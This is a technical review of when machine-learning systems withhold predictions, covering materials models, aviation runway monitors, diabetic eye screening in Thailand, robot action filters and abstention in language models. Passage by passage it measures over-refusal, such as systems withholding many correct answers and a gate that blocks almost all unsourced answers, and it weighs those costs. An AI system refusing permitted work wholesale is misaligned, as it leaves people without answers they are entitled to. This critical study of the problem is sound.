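When a model predicts a number, such as the strength of a steel, someone has to decide how large an error makes the prediction wrong. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted a prediction as good if its error was smaller than the average distance between the true values and their mean. This is a low standard, roughly equivalent to beating a model that always predicts the mean.

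The score estimates how densely the training examples cluster around a new material. The tests covered four types of model on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, with test examples that differed from the training data to varying degrees. The table shows some of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, which count good predictions as positives.

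| Data and model | Poor predictions before refusal | Poor predictions among those accepted | Good predictions among those refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random forest | 43% | 4% | about 13% |
| Synthetic data, random forest | 27% | 7% | about 31% |
| Steel strength, neural networks | 51% | 36% | about 25% |
| Superconductors, linear models | 57% | 39% | about 26% |
| Superconductors, random forest | 38% | 38% | Practically none refused |

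The diffusion result is excellent, with most refusals justified and few poor predictions accepted. But for seven of the 20 combinations, the threshold with the best F1 accepted almost every prediction, as in the last row. Schultz and colleagues also chose each threshold using the same data they used to measure the results, so performance on new materials is likely to be worse.

The standard for a good prediction matters as much as the score. On the synthetic data, Schultz and colleagues tightened the permitted error to a quarter of its original size and then to a hundredth, choosing a new threshold each time. The share of accepted predictions that failed the standard was 3% at a quarter and 81% at a hundredth. Familiarity can indicate that a model has learned enough to be roughly right, but it is a poor guide to which of two roughly right predictions is more precise.

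The score worked much better for groups of predictions than for individual ones. When the researchers grouped predictions by familiarity, the score perfectly separated groups with low average error from groups with high average error in 16 of the 20 combinations. Chance explains much of the difference between the group and individual results, because a poor model is sometimes close to the right answer and a good one sometimes misses. A refusal rule is applied to one material at a time, so the results for individual predictions are the relevant ones.

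Unfamiliarity can also indicate that the model's error bars are wrong. Schultz and colleagues tested this on the same groups, and the score perfectly separated accurate error bars from inaccurate ones in nine of the 20 combinations. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions* (2024) found this kind of domain check informative about both predictions and error bars for almost all the properties it covered. An error bar serves the same purpose for a numerical prediction as a confidence score does for a class label. A system that refuses predictions with wide error bars can therefore also use a measure of familiarity to identify materials for which a narrow error bar shouldn't be trusted.

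## Refusal in aviation, medicine and robotics

Most experiments so far end when the system withholds a prediction. A working system then uses a fallback, such as another sensor, a specialist, a repeat measurement or a safer action. Chow's model gives every refusal the same loss, but in practice the loss depends on how often the fallback is wrong, how long it takes and how much work it creates.

Suppose a prediction has a 15% chance of being wrong, the fallback would be wrong 10% of the time on similar inputs, and the delay from using the fallback is 2% as bad as a mistake. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.15 for answering and 0.12 for refusing, so the system should refuse. If the fallback were wrong 14% of the time, the expected loss from refusing would be 0.16, and the system should answer. The fallback may be less accurate on refused inputs than on average, because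 people often struggle with the same inputs as the model. Flagging the prediction instead of withholding it avoids the delay, but helps only if somebody can act on the flag in time.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes a test of refusal in aviation. A network finds the runway in images taken during a landing, and a later step uses the result to calculate the aircraft's position. Three monitors check each image, and any of them can reject it.

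The operating-conditions monitor compares the aircraft's position, roll, pitch and yaw with preset limits. For example, the aircraft must be no more than 3 nautical miles away, on an approach path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. In flight, GPS and motion sensors would supply these figures.

The OOD monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges without using the network, and rejects the image if any of these values is extreme compared with the training images. The researchers use the term "OOD monitoring" only for checks of this kind. They class MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance as out-of-model-scope monitoring, which looks for inputs the network gets wrong, because an alarm from these scores could mean that the image is unfamiliar or that the network has misread a familiar one.

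Their own out-of-model-scope monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box that uses the last layer's values for correct detections in training. It has to run after the network, while the other two monitors run before it.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data. The network either missed the runway or marked its position too inaccurately in 20.2% of the images. The refusal totals and the last column in the table are calculated from the published figures.

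| Monitors | Images refused | Right answers withheld | Mistakes delivered | Error rate among delivered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Out of model scope | 10.6% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and out of model scope | 27.7% | 20.3% | 12.7% | 17.6% |
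| All three | 40.8% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors nearly halved the number of wrong answers delivered, but mainly by reducing the number of answers given. Refusing the same share of images at random would have delivered wrong answers on 12.0% of images, compared with 10.5% with the monitors. About three-quarters of the withheld answers were right.

The out-of-model-scope monitor was the most selective. The network was wrong on 38% of the images it refused, compared with about 22% for each of the other monitors, which is barely above the network's overall error rate. When the OOD monitor was added to the other two, the system refused another 13% of images, but the delivered answers were no more accurate. The researchers argue that the monitors complement each other because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. But three monitors that refused images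 at random would show the same pattern.

Corrupted images gave very different results. All figures in this table are percentages of the images with that corruption.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | OOD monitor: refusals | OOD monitor: mistakes delivered | Out-of-model-scope monitor: refusals | Out-of-model-scope monitor: mistakes delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
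| Strong noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |

Noise changes an image's basic properties so much that the OOD monitor refused almost every noisy image. Most of these refusals were justified when the noise was strong, but with mild noise the network was right on more than two-thirds of the images. The out-of-model-scope monitor uses values from inside the network, which noise also disturbs. It accepted most noisy images even when the network was wrong on four out of five. Neither monitor caught many of the mistakes caused by frosted blur.

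The researchers accept a high refusal rate on corrupted images because such images are rare. That is reasonable for camera noise, but fog is common at some airports, and pilots need help most when they can't see the runway. Fog is outside the system's declared operating conditions, but the monitor for those conditions couldn't detect it because the dataset had no weather information.

After a refusal, the pilot or other instruments have to guide the landing. The study counts each image separately and doesn't measure how well this fallback works. Losing one image matters little if the camera soon takes a usable one, but fog can affect every image for the rest of the approach. GPS is an obvious fallback, but the operating-conditions monitor also needs it for position, so the system would lose both if the GPS signal failed. Flagging a doubtful estimate instead of withholding it would let the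 pilot compare it with the other instruments, but the aircraft would keep descending in the meantime. The researchers conclude that the monitors still withhold too many correct estimates for use in safety-critical systems.

### Aviation guidance and checks inside the network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, issued guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It asks developers to build systems that can

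- give an indication of confidence in each output;
- check that inputs stay within the specified operating conditions, in both range and distribution;
- check that outputs and confidence stay within specified limits;
- record the results of these checks.

Range and distribution are separate requirements because an input can be within the permitted limits and still be unusual. If nearly all the training images came from approaches at about 3 degrees, an image from a 3.75-degree approach would be within the 3.8-degree limit but unlike most of the training data.

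These objectives require monitoring but not refusal, and they set no thresholds. A developer could meet them by showing the pilot a flag. Engineers can also use the recordings to check whether inputs are drifting from what they assumed during development.

EASA describes the guidance as a first, non-definitive set of objectives. In November 2025 it opened a three-month consultation on a formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, with a second proposal planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

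The guidance also covers a system's internal picture of its situation, which is hard to check in a neural network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) proposed discarding a landing estimate if the network has not found enough of the features it needs. The network locates the four corners of a runway, and on a typical approach an error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

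The network divides an image into 256 patches and computes 384 features for each. A separate algorithm learns 512 patterns of features, such that a combination of eight closely reproduces the features of a patch. Some patterns correspond to runway structure, such as the markings at the start of the runway, and others to image style. To tell the two kinds apart, the researchers compared images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. A pattern that appears in about 10% of patches from every source probably reflects something all runways share, while one that appears in 30% of the simulator's patches and almost nowhere else probably reflects the simulator's graphics. The more widely shared half of the patterns accounted for about 82% of the weight in the network's estimates.

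The monitor adds points for each useful pattern in an image and converts the total into a probability that the image is usable. The total starts at zero or below, and a pattern can only raise it, so the system refuses unless it finds evidence that the image is usable. Suppose the total starts at −3 and three patterns are worth 2, 1.5 and 1 points. If all three are present, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If only the 2-point pattern is present, the total is −1 and the probability is 27%.

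A version that used just 34 patterns separated images containing the runway from crops that left it out, with an AUROC of 96%. Refusal is right when the runway is missing, since any estimate of its corners would be meaningless. But detecting a missing runway is much easier than spotting a bad estimate when the runway is in view. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4 because it was far off on some images, such as those where something partly hid the runway. A pilot would most need a refusal on these images, and Valentin and colleagues didn't test the monitor on them separately.

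### Eye screening in Thai clinics

The best-known field study of refusal in medicine involved a quality check instead of an OOD score. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system at eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and a network looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The network had learned from high-quality photographs, so the system refused any below a quality threshold.

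Nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour. *MIT Technology Review*'s 2020 article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the system refused more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were refused had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses spent time retaking or editing refused photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a refused photograph showed no disease. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, concerns about the time, cost and travel that patients might face also influenced how the clinics used the system.

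Under the older process, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks, and Beede and colleagues found that results typically came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. The new system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, so patients lost most of its benefit when it refused a photograph.

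The system could have given a provisional result for a poor photograph, flagged it as doubtful, and let the nurse choose between a retake and a referral. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who also develops AI for retinal disease, told *MIT Technology Review* that such systems should be part of a process in which people discuss uncertainty instead of simply rejecting it. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. However, most nurses in the study said they could recognise retinopathy but did not know how to judge its severity, which affects whether a patient needs a referral. A doubtful result might therefore have reassured some patients who needed treatment.

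A later trial suggests that specialists reading the same photographs would not have been a more accurate fallback. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested the approach on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and regional specialists who read the same images detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without sight-threatening retinopathy.

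Suppose a system refuses photographs of 200 patients who have the disease, and both the network and the specialists are as accurate on these as they were on average. The specialists would miss about 30 cases and the network about 17. Sending the photographs to specialists would therefore cause a delay and about 13 more missed cases. It would be worthwhile only if poor image quality reduced the network's accuracy well below the specialists'. That is possible, but neither study reports how accurate the withheld predictions would have been.

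An in-person examination should detect more disease than a photograph, but only if the patient attends. In another screening study, reported in The Hospitalist, 42.5% of photographs taken in primary care were unusable, compared with 14.5% in specialist settings. The rates of follow-up appointments were 58% and 80%, respectively. If 58% of refused patients attended an examination that found every case, it would detect only 58% of the disease among them, far less than the network's average of 91.4%. However, the network might be much less accurate than its average on poor photographs.

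The best response also depends on why the photograph is unusable. Some of the primary-care photographs showed an eyelid or the curtains on the wall instead of the retina. An OOD score could probably detect these while the patient was still in the chair, and the nurse could take another photograph within a minute. If the lens of the patient's eye is cloudy, a retake is much less likely to help, and the patient needs a referral. If the system refuses both photographs without giving a reason, the nurse has to work out whether to retake the photograph or refer the patient.

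Referrals also add to specialists' workload. In the Thai trial, 2,412 patients (31.5%) needed a referral because of suspected disease, unusable photographs or poor eyesight. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the trial doesn't show how much reading time a system would save if it consulted them only after refusals. Given Jabbour and colleagues' results, a hospital can't assume that clinicians will be as accurate after a refusal as when working alone.

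### Robot actions that look familiar

A robot has less time for a fallback. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that check each action before carrying it out. A dynamics model, a network that has learned how actions change the robot's surroundings, predicts the result of the proposed action. The system computes an OOD score from this prediction and rejects the action if the score is above a threshold. The threshold is set with a conformal method so that the system accepts a chosen share of familiar actions, say 90%.

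The score can fail because it depends on the dynamics model's prediction. Suppose engineers train the model only on runs without collisions. Near an obstacle, these runs contain only actions that avoid it, so the model never learns what happens when the robot steers towards it. The model may then predict nearly the same result for every action. That result resembles the training data, so the system accepts an action that causes a crash.

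Yu and colleagues worked out when a system can accept an action whose result it predicts badly. For example, a familiar action might have a score 0.5 below the threshold and a predicted result that is wrong by 0.1. If the steering then changes by 2 units, and each unit moves the true result by 1 but the predicted result by only 0.2, the true result moves by 2 and the prediction by 0.4. The prediction is now wrong by at least 2 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.5. If the score can rise no faster than the prediction moves, it rises by at most 0.4 and stays below the threshold, so the system still accepts the action.

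A stricter threshold would reject this action, but it would also reject more familiar ones. Combining several dynamics models doesn't reliably help either, because models trained on the same data can make the same errors. In a simulated steering task, disagreement between the models sometimes fell as the action became more unusual.

Yu and colleagues instead added a penalty during training when the predicted result responds too weakly to small changes in the action. They applied it only where there are many similar training examples, because forcing a strong response elsewhere could make poor predictions worse. The penalty makes predictions for unfamiliar actions less likely to look like predictions for familiar ones, but it doesn't ensure that they are right.

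Another way to test a learned dynamics model without knowing the true result is to run it forwards and then backwards in time. In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) trained a model of magnetised fluids to do this. After ten steps forwards and ten back, the model should return to its starting point, and the distance by which it misses indicates how far to trust the forecast. Withholding the least consistent 20% of forecasts reduced the average error by 15%. The check has a weakness much like the one in the robots. If the backward model leads from many different end points to the same start, the miss can be small even when the forecast is badly wrong.

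### After the system rejects an action

In the simplest version of the robot system, the fallback is to sample several alternative actions and carry out the one with the lowest OOD score. Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle while a controller proposed random actions. The flow-matching score estimates how common a predicted result is in the training data. The last column is calculated from the published shares of rejected actions and of executed actions that were still above the threshold.

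| OOD score | Dynamics model | Runs without a collision | Actions rejected | Rejections where the replacement was also above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | Ordinary | 60% | 34% | about 80% |
| KNN | With penalty | 80% | 32% | about 51% |
| Flow matching | Ordinary | 91% | 31% | about 50% |
| Flow matching | With penalty | 96% | 32% | about 32% |
| Disagreement | Ordinary | 38% | 46% | about 71% |
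| Disagreement | With penalty | 44% | 43% | about 70% |

The penalty made the vehicle safer with every out-of-distribution score, while the share of rejected actions hardly changed. The safety gain therefore came from better choices about which actions to reject and what to do instead, rather than simply from more caution.

When the system rejected an action, the replacement was also unfamiliar by its own standard in about 32% to 80% of cases. The system had to act, so it carried out the least unfamiliar action it had found. The same score triggers the refusal and chooses the fallback, so a blind spot in the dynamics model can affect both. A separate fallback, such as stopping, wouldn't depend on the score, but stopping isn't safe for every machine.

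A flag would be of little use here unless the robot also slowed down or stopped. In one test, a real robot moved at half a metre per second, so it would travel another metre if a person took two seconds to react. With flow matching, the penalty raised the share of successful runs from 90% to 100% over 50 trials. With KNN, the share rose only from 24% to 38%. KNN rejected less than 5% of actions, which suggests that it was missing dangerous ones.

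Refusals can also stop a robot from finishing its task. In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filter in this test also looked several steps ahead to avoid situations where every possible action would be unfamiliar. The table gives results over 1,000 trials, with completion rates calculated from the other two outcomes.

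| Dynamics model and share of familiar actions to accept | Failed | Unfinished | Completed | Actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 90% | 11.8% | 1.3% | 86.9% | 15.4% |
| With penalty, 95% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 90.8% | 10.0% |
| With penalty, 90% | 4.7% | 5.3% | 90.0% | 19.9% |
| With penalty, 80% | 4.6% | 15.7% | 79.7% | 32.2% |

Tightening the threshold from 95% to 90% prevented 38 failures per 1,000 trials and left 46 more tasks unfinished. This is worthwhile if a failure is more than about 1.2 times as bad as an unfinished task. Tightening it further to 80% prevented only one more failure and left another 104 tasks unfinished, which would rarely be worthwhile.

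Better detection improved results more than a stricter threshold did. The system with the penalty and the loosest threshold had fewer failures, fewer unfinished tasks and fewer rejected actions than the ordinary system.

These figures don't show how many of the rejected actions would have been harmless. With a weaker controller and no filter, the arm completed 66% of its runs, so some rejections probably interrupted runs that would have succeeded. Researchers could count these rejections by restarting the simulation at each one and carrying out the original action. They would have to simulate the rest of the run, because an action that looks harmless at first may make the top block fall several steps later.

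## Withholding answers from language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An engineer can withhold the finished text just like a class label, but it is harder to say which inputs are OOD. The pet classifier was trained on a known set of photographs, whereas a modern language model is trained on much of the web, so almost any prompt resembles something in its training data, and few developers publish that data.

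### What to compare a prompt with

Researchers therefore measure distance from something narrower, usually the fine-tuning set, which is the smaller collection of examples that developers use to adapt a general model to one task. An engineer could also compare a prompt with a product's intended topics or with prompts that users have sent before.

These choices can give different results. If a pet insurer's chatbot is asked about income tax, the question is off-topic, but the model may well answer it correctly. A question about a policy launched last week is on-topic but unlike past prompts, and the model has no information about the policy unless someone supplies it. A question about who won last month's dog show resembles many older questions, but the model also lacks the answer if its training ended before the show.

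A right answer exists in all three cases, so most unfamiliar prompts are more like the cartoon cat than the car. Refusing all of them can withhold many correct answers.

### A calibrator for question answering

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured this waste in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and used five other question sets as OOD data. The model answered each question by picking out a stretch of words from a passage. It answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, between 40% and 48% of those in four of the other sets, and 18% in the fifth.

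On the mixture of SQuAD and OOD questions, the same MSP, here the probability of the model's chosen answer, corresponded to different accuracies. At an MSP of 0.6, about 80% of answers to SQuAD questions were right, but only 45% of answers to OOD questions were. A single MSP threshold therefore withholds too many answers to SQuAD questions and too few to OOD questions.

Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. The calibrator was a random forest with seven inputs: the five highest answer probabilities, the length of the answer and the length of the passage. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one OOD set, then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and a different OOD set. The table gives the share of questions each rule could answer while meeting a required accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of OOD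 sets.

| Rule | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detector alone | 37.9% | 14.3% |
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP, with BERT also trained on the known OOD set | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known OOD set | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The OOD detector had the same inputs, training data and type of model as the best calibrator, but it learned to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. This difference alone lowered coverage by 18 points. Even a perfect detector, which answered every SQuAD question and refused all others, would have reached only 50% coverage at 81% accuracy.

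Of the calibrator's inputs, passage length came closest to indicating that a question was unfamiliar, because it differs a lot between question sets. It helped, but only alongside the answer probabilities, which measure confidence. Removing passage length lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, while removing the answer probabilities instead lowered it to 24.6%.

We can also estimate how many right answers each rule withheld, since Kamath and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two kinds of question. We calculated the figures in this table from their averages, at 80% accuracy.

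| Rule | SQuAD questions answered | OOD questions answered | Withheld SQuAD answers that were right | Withheld OOD answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59% | 37% | about 64% | about 28% |
| Calibrator | 76% | 36% | about 55% | about 27% |

The calibrator gained its extra coverage by answering more of the familiar questions rather than by refusing more of the unfamiliar ones. More than a quarter of the answers it withheld on out-of-distribution (OOD) questions were right. If it had refused every OOD question, 39% of the OOD answers withheld would have been right.

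These counts depend on strict marking, which accepts only the listed answers. In one pairing of datasets, Kamath and colleagues examined 100 confident answers marked wrong and found that 62 were acceptable alternatives or differed from a listed answer only in where they began or ended. Some of the withheld answers marked right were also lucky. In another pairing, 65 of 100 withheld answers marked right came from passages with only one phrase that could plausibly answer the question.

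If an engineer has examples of the exact kind of OOD question that users will ask, they are better used to train the model to answer than to train a calibrator to decide when to refuse. Training BERT on such examples and then applying MSP gave an average risk of 16.4%, compared with 17.9% for training a calibrator.

### Embedding distance and perplexity

A model that writes a summary or a translation has no single probability for its answer. The closest equivalent is perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens it writes. If it gave each of those tokens a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4.

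Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that perplexity was a poor indicator of unfamiliar text. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarising model, on BBC news articles. Its perplexity was typically lower on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on new BBC articles. For some CNN articles, the model wrote only "All images are copyrighted".

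Their OOD score uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token. Averaging these over a text gives one embedding for the input and another for the output. The score, relative Mahalanobis distance, is

distance from the fine-tuning texts − distance from general web text.

The score is a text's Mahalanobis distance from the BBC data minus its Mahalanobis distance from web text. The subtraction matters because some texts are far from both. An article at a distance of 700 from the BBC data and 850 from web text scores −150 and counts as familiar, while a chat transcript at 700 and 600 scores +100 and counts as unfamiliar.

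To decide what to withhold, Ren and colleagues ranked all the texts by perplexity and again by distance, converted each rank into a percentile, and added the two. A text at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 110, so the system withholds it before a text at the 60th and 30th, which scores 90. Percentiles put both measures on the same scale, but a system in use would need a stored list of texts to rank against, and a text's score would change if that list contained more chat transcripts.

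Paid raters graded summaries of 100 texts from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat transcripts. The table shows how well some out-of-distribution scores detected CNN and Daily Mail articles. It also shows, for each score, the area under a curve of average summary quality against the share of summaries withheld. Higher is better in both columns.

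| Score, computed on the output | AUROC for detecting CNN and Daily Mail | Area under the quality curve |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 42.4% | 0.458 |
| Classifier trained to separate BBC from web text | 98.9% | 0.441 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95.8% | 0.474 |
| Perplexity plus relative distance | not reported | 0.478 |

The classifier was the best method in the table at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but the worst at choosing what to withhold. It gave CNN articles and Reddit stories similar scores, whereas the distance-based score placed CNN articles between BBC articles and the rest, matching the relative quality of their summaries.

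Ren and colleagues report that using the combined score to withhold summaries removed almost none from the BBC, CNN or Daily Mail until 30% of the total had been withheld. If the withheld summaries were typical of their sources, the average rating at 70% coverage would be about 2.95, a modest gain over 2.7 with no refusals. Answering only for BBC articles would raise the average to 3.5, but would cut coverage to 25% and discard the CNN and Daily Mail summaries that raters liked nearly as much.

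Perplexity matched the raters' judgements better on BBC articles, and distance matched them better on chat transcripts. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.05 for distance on BBC articles. On chat transcripts it was 0.07 for perplexity and 0.31 for distance. Each figure comes from only 100 texts, but the results are consistent with the best rule from the earlier section, which needs both a confidence term and an OOD term.

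The translation model sometimes did well on unfamiliar inputs. The distance score separated a 2014 set of news sentences from the familiar test data with an AUROC of about 80%, but the news translations scored 0.73 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, while the familiar ones scored 0.67. A system that refused the news sentences as OOD would have withheld some of the model's better translations.

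### Hybrid and token-level scores

A plain sum of percentiles lets the OOD score reorder familiar inputs, the same objection that Xia and Bouganis raised against weighted sums. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, proposed a partial remedy. Their method takes two inputs, a measure of the model's ignorance, such as Mahalanobis distance, and a measure of ambiguity, such as 1 − MSP. For most texts the score is

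(1 − α) × rank by ignorance + α × rank by ambiguity,

where α is between 0 and 1. For texts that are clearly familiar, the method drops the first term and ranks by ambiguity alone. With α at 0.5, an unfamiliar comment ranked 900th of 1,000 for ignorance and 300th for ambiguity scores 600.

People often disagree on the tasks tested, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. A sarcastic comment can closely resemble the training data and still be hard to label, so distance alone would miss it. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that the hybrid beat the best existing methods on toxicity and other ambiguous tasks. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) later revised the formula and studied abstention on medical text, including predicting from hospital notes whether a patient would die. These are all classification tasks with a fixed list of labels, so the results are weak evidence about models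 that write free text.

Averaging embeddings over a long answer can also hide unusual tokens. For example, suppose familiar tokens lie close to zero along one direction. If half of an answer's tokens are at +3 and half at −3, their average is 0 and the answer looks ordinary, whereas averaging their squared distances from zero gives 9. This cancellation may be one reason earlier research found distance scores for whole texts ineffective on large language models.

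*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a Mahalanobis distance for each generated token, using the same formula as for images but with token embeddings in place of image features. The method repeats this at every layer of the network, and a small supervised model trained on labelled examples combines the layers' distances into one score. In tests on eleven datasets, the token-level distance matched or beat the leading methods at choosing which answers to withhold.

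That result supports the use of embeddings more than it supports OOD detection. Once a model has learned from labelled answers which distances go with mistakes, its output estimates the chance of an error. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator and Heng and Soh's adapted scores have the same advantage and need the same kind of labels. Researchers still study the older scores. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) includes both Mahalanobis distance and hybrid methods in its study of uncertainty under noise.

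### Two systems from 2026 that combine several signals

Newer systems combine more signals, but few of those signals measure unfamiliarity. *Improving LLM Reliability Through Hybrid Abstention and Adaptive Detection* (Sharma, Tapas and Patra, 2026) describes a layer of five detectors that can block a language model's output. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) describes a system that combines an instruction to abstain with a gate based on three signals.

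| System | Signal | What it measures | Unfamiliarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Safety | Toxic language, self-harm and attempts to get round safeguards | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Confidence | Perplexity, entropy and variance of token probabilities | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Knowledge boundary | Recent dates or events in the prompt, and hedging in a draft answer | Partly |
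| Sharma and colleagues | Context | Whether tone and formality suit the subject | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Repetition | Similarity to the model's recent replies | No |
| Hintsanen | Self-consistency | Agreement between three answers to the same question | No |
| Hintsanen | Paraphrase stability | Agreement after rewording the question | No |
| Hintsanen | Citation coverage | Share of the answer's words found in the supplied text | No |

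The knowledge-boundary detector comes closest to out-of-distribution scoring. It could flag the question about last month's dog show if the prompt gave a date, but it doesn't compare the prompt with any training data.

In the first system, each detector has its own threshold, and any one detector can block an answer. The thresholds vary with the subject and the user's trust level. The safety threshold, for example, is 0.8 by default, 0.95 for medical questions and 0.70 for creative writing. This is sensible, because mistakes matter more in some settings than in others. But the published confidence score rises with perplexity and entropy, and the published rule withholds an answer when the score is below its threshold. Taken literally, the two formulas would withhold the most confident answers, so the working system presumably reverses the score first.

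Sharma and colleagues' results also mostly concern how well the layer blocks unsafe prompts, not whether it withholds wrong answers. Adapting the thresholds to the subject cut the number of harmless prompts blocked from 15 to 3. In its strictest mode, the layer caught every unsafe prompt, but half of the prompts it blocked were harmless.

Hintsanen's gate does aim at unsupported answers. It computes

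support deficit = 1 − (self-consistency + paraphrase stability + citation coverage) / 3

and blocks the answer if the result is above 0.55. Suppose all three answers agree (1.0), rewording the question changes little (0.8) and 60% of the answer's words appear in the supplied text. The deficit is 0.2 and the system answers. With values of 0.67, 0.4 and 0.1 the deficit is 0.61 and it refuses.

The test had 50 items, ten of each of five kinds, and three older OpenAI models. With the gate alone, every model answered all ten answerable questions. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini consistently repeated one side, and the gate let through seven of the ten answers. The instruction alone caught all ten of these conflicts with both models, but it also led them to refuse one of the ten answerable questions. Combining the gate and the instruction gave 96% to 98%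 accuracy. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone was just as accurate, so the gate improved accuracy only for GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest model.

Hintsanen also gave the models 100 general-knowledge questions with no supplied text. The gate blocked the answers to 98 to 100 of them. Citation coverage is zero without a text, so the other two signals must total at least 1.35 out of 2 for an answer to pass. The study counted every answer as a hallucination because no text supported it, even if it was correct. The test shows that the gate can enforce a rule against unsupported answers, but it doesn't measure how many correct answers that rule blocks.

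### An outside threshold or a model trained to abstain

The systems described so far decide whether to withhold an answer from outside the model, by comparing a score with a threshold. Developers can instead train the model itself to reply "I don't know". The two approaches are hard to compare because they answer different numbers of questions. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy may look safer than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers.

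In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched coverage by measuring how many questions each trained model answered, then setting the outside threshold so that the other system answered the same number. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without giving the models any text to consult.

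They also split the remaining risk into its causes. If a model starts with an error rate r₀ and the system answers a share c of the questions, then

risk = r₀ / c − net corrections / questions answered − (1 − c) / c × share of withheld answers that were wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and the system withholds 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. Ten of the remaining 60 answers are wrong, a risk of 16.7%. The formula gives the same result, 0.667 − 0 − 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.167. If training also corrects four of those ten answers without making any right answers wrong, the risk falls to 10%, although the system is no better at choosing what to withhold.

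Most of the advantage of training came from the model learning to answer more questions correctly. TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, rewards a model with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model had got wrong. An outside threshold on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, did just as well, at 84.6%, but TruthRL also answered more questions correctly. With a threshold on plain token probabilities, the share was only 59.5%, so about two in five of the withheld answers were right.

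Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model only to answer accurately and used an outside threshold to decide when it should refuse. The table shows average risk at matched coverage. Both outside thresholds use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations and labelled answers to predict whether an answer is right.

| Trained method | Risk of the trained model | Outside threshold, original model | Outside threshold, model trained for accuracy |
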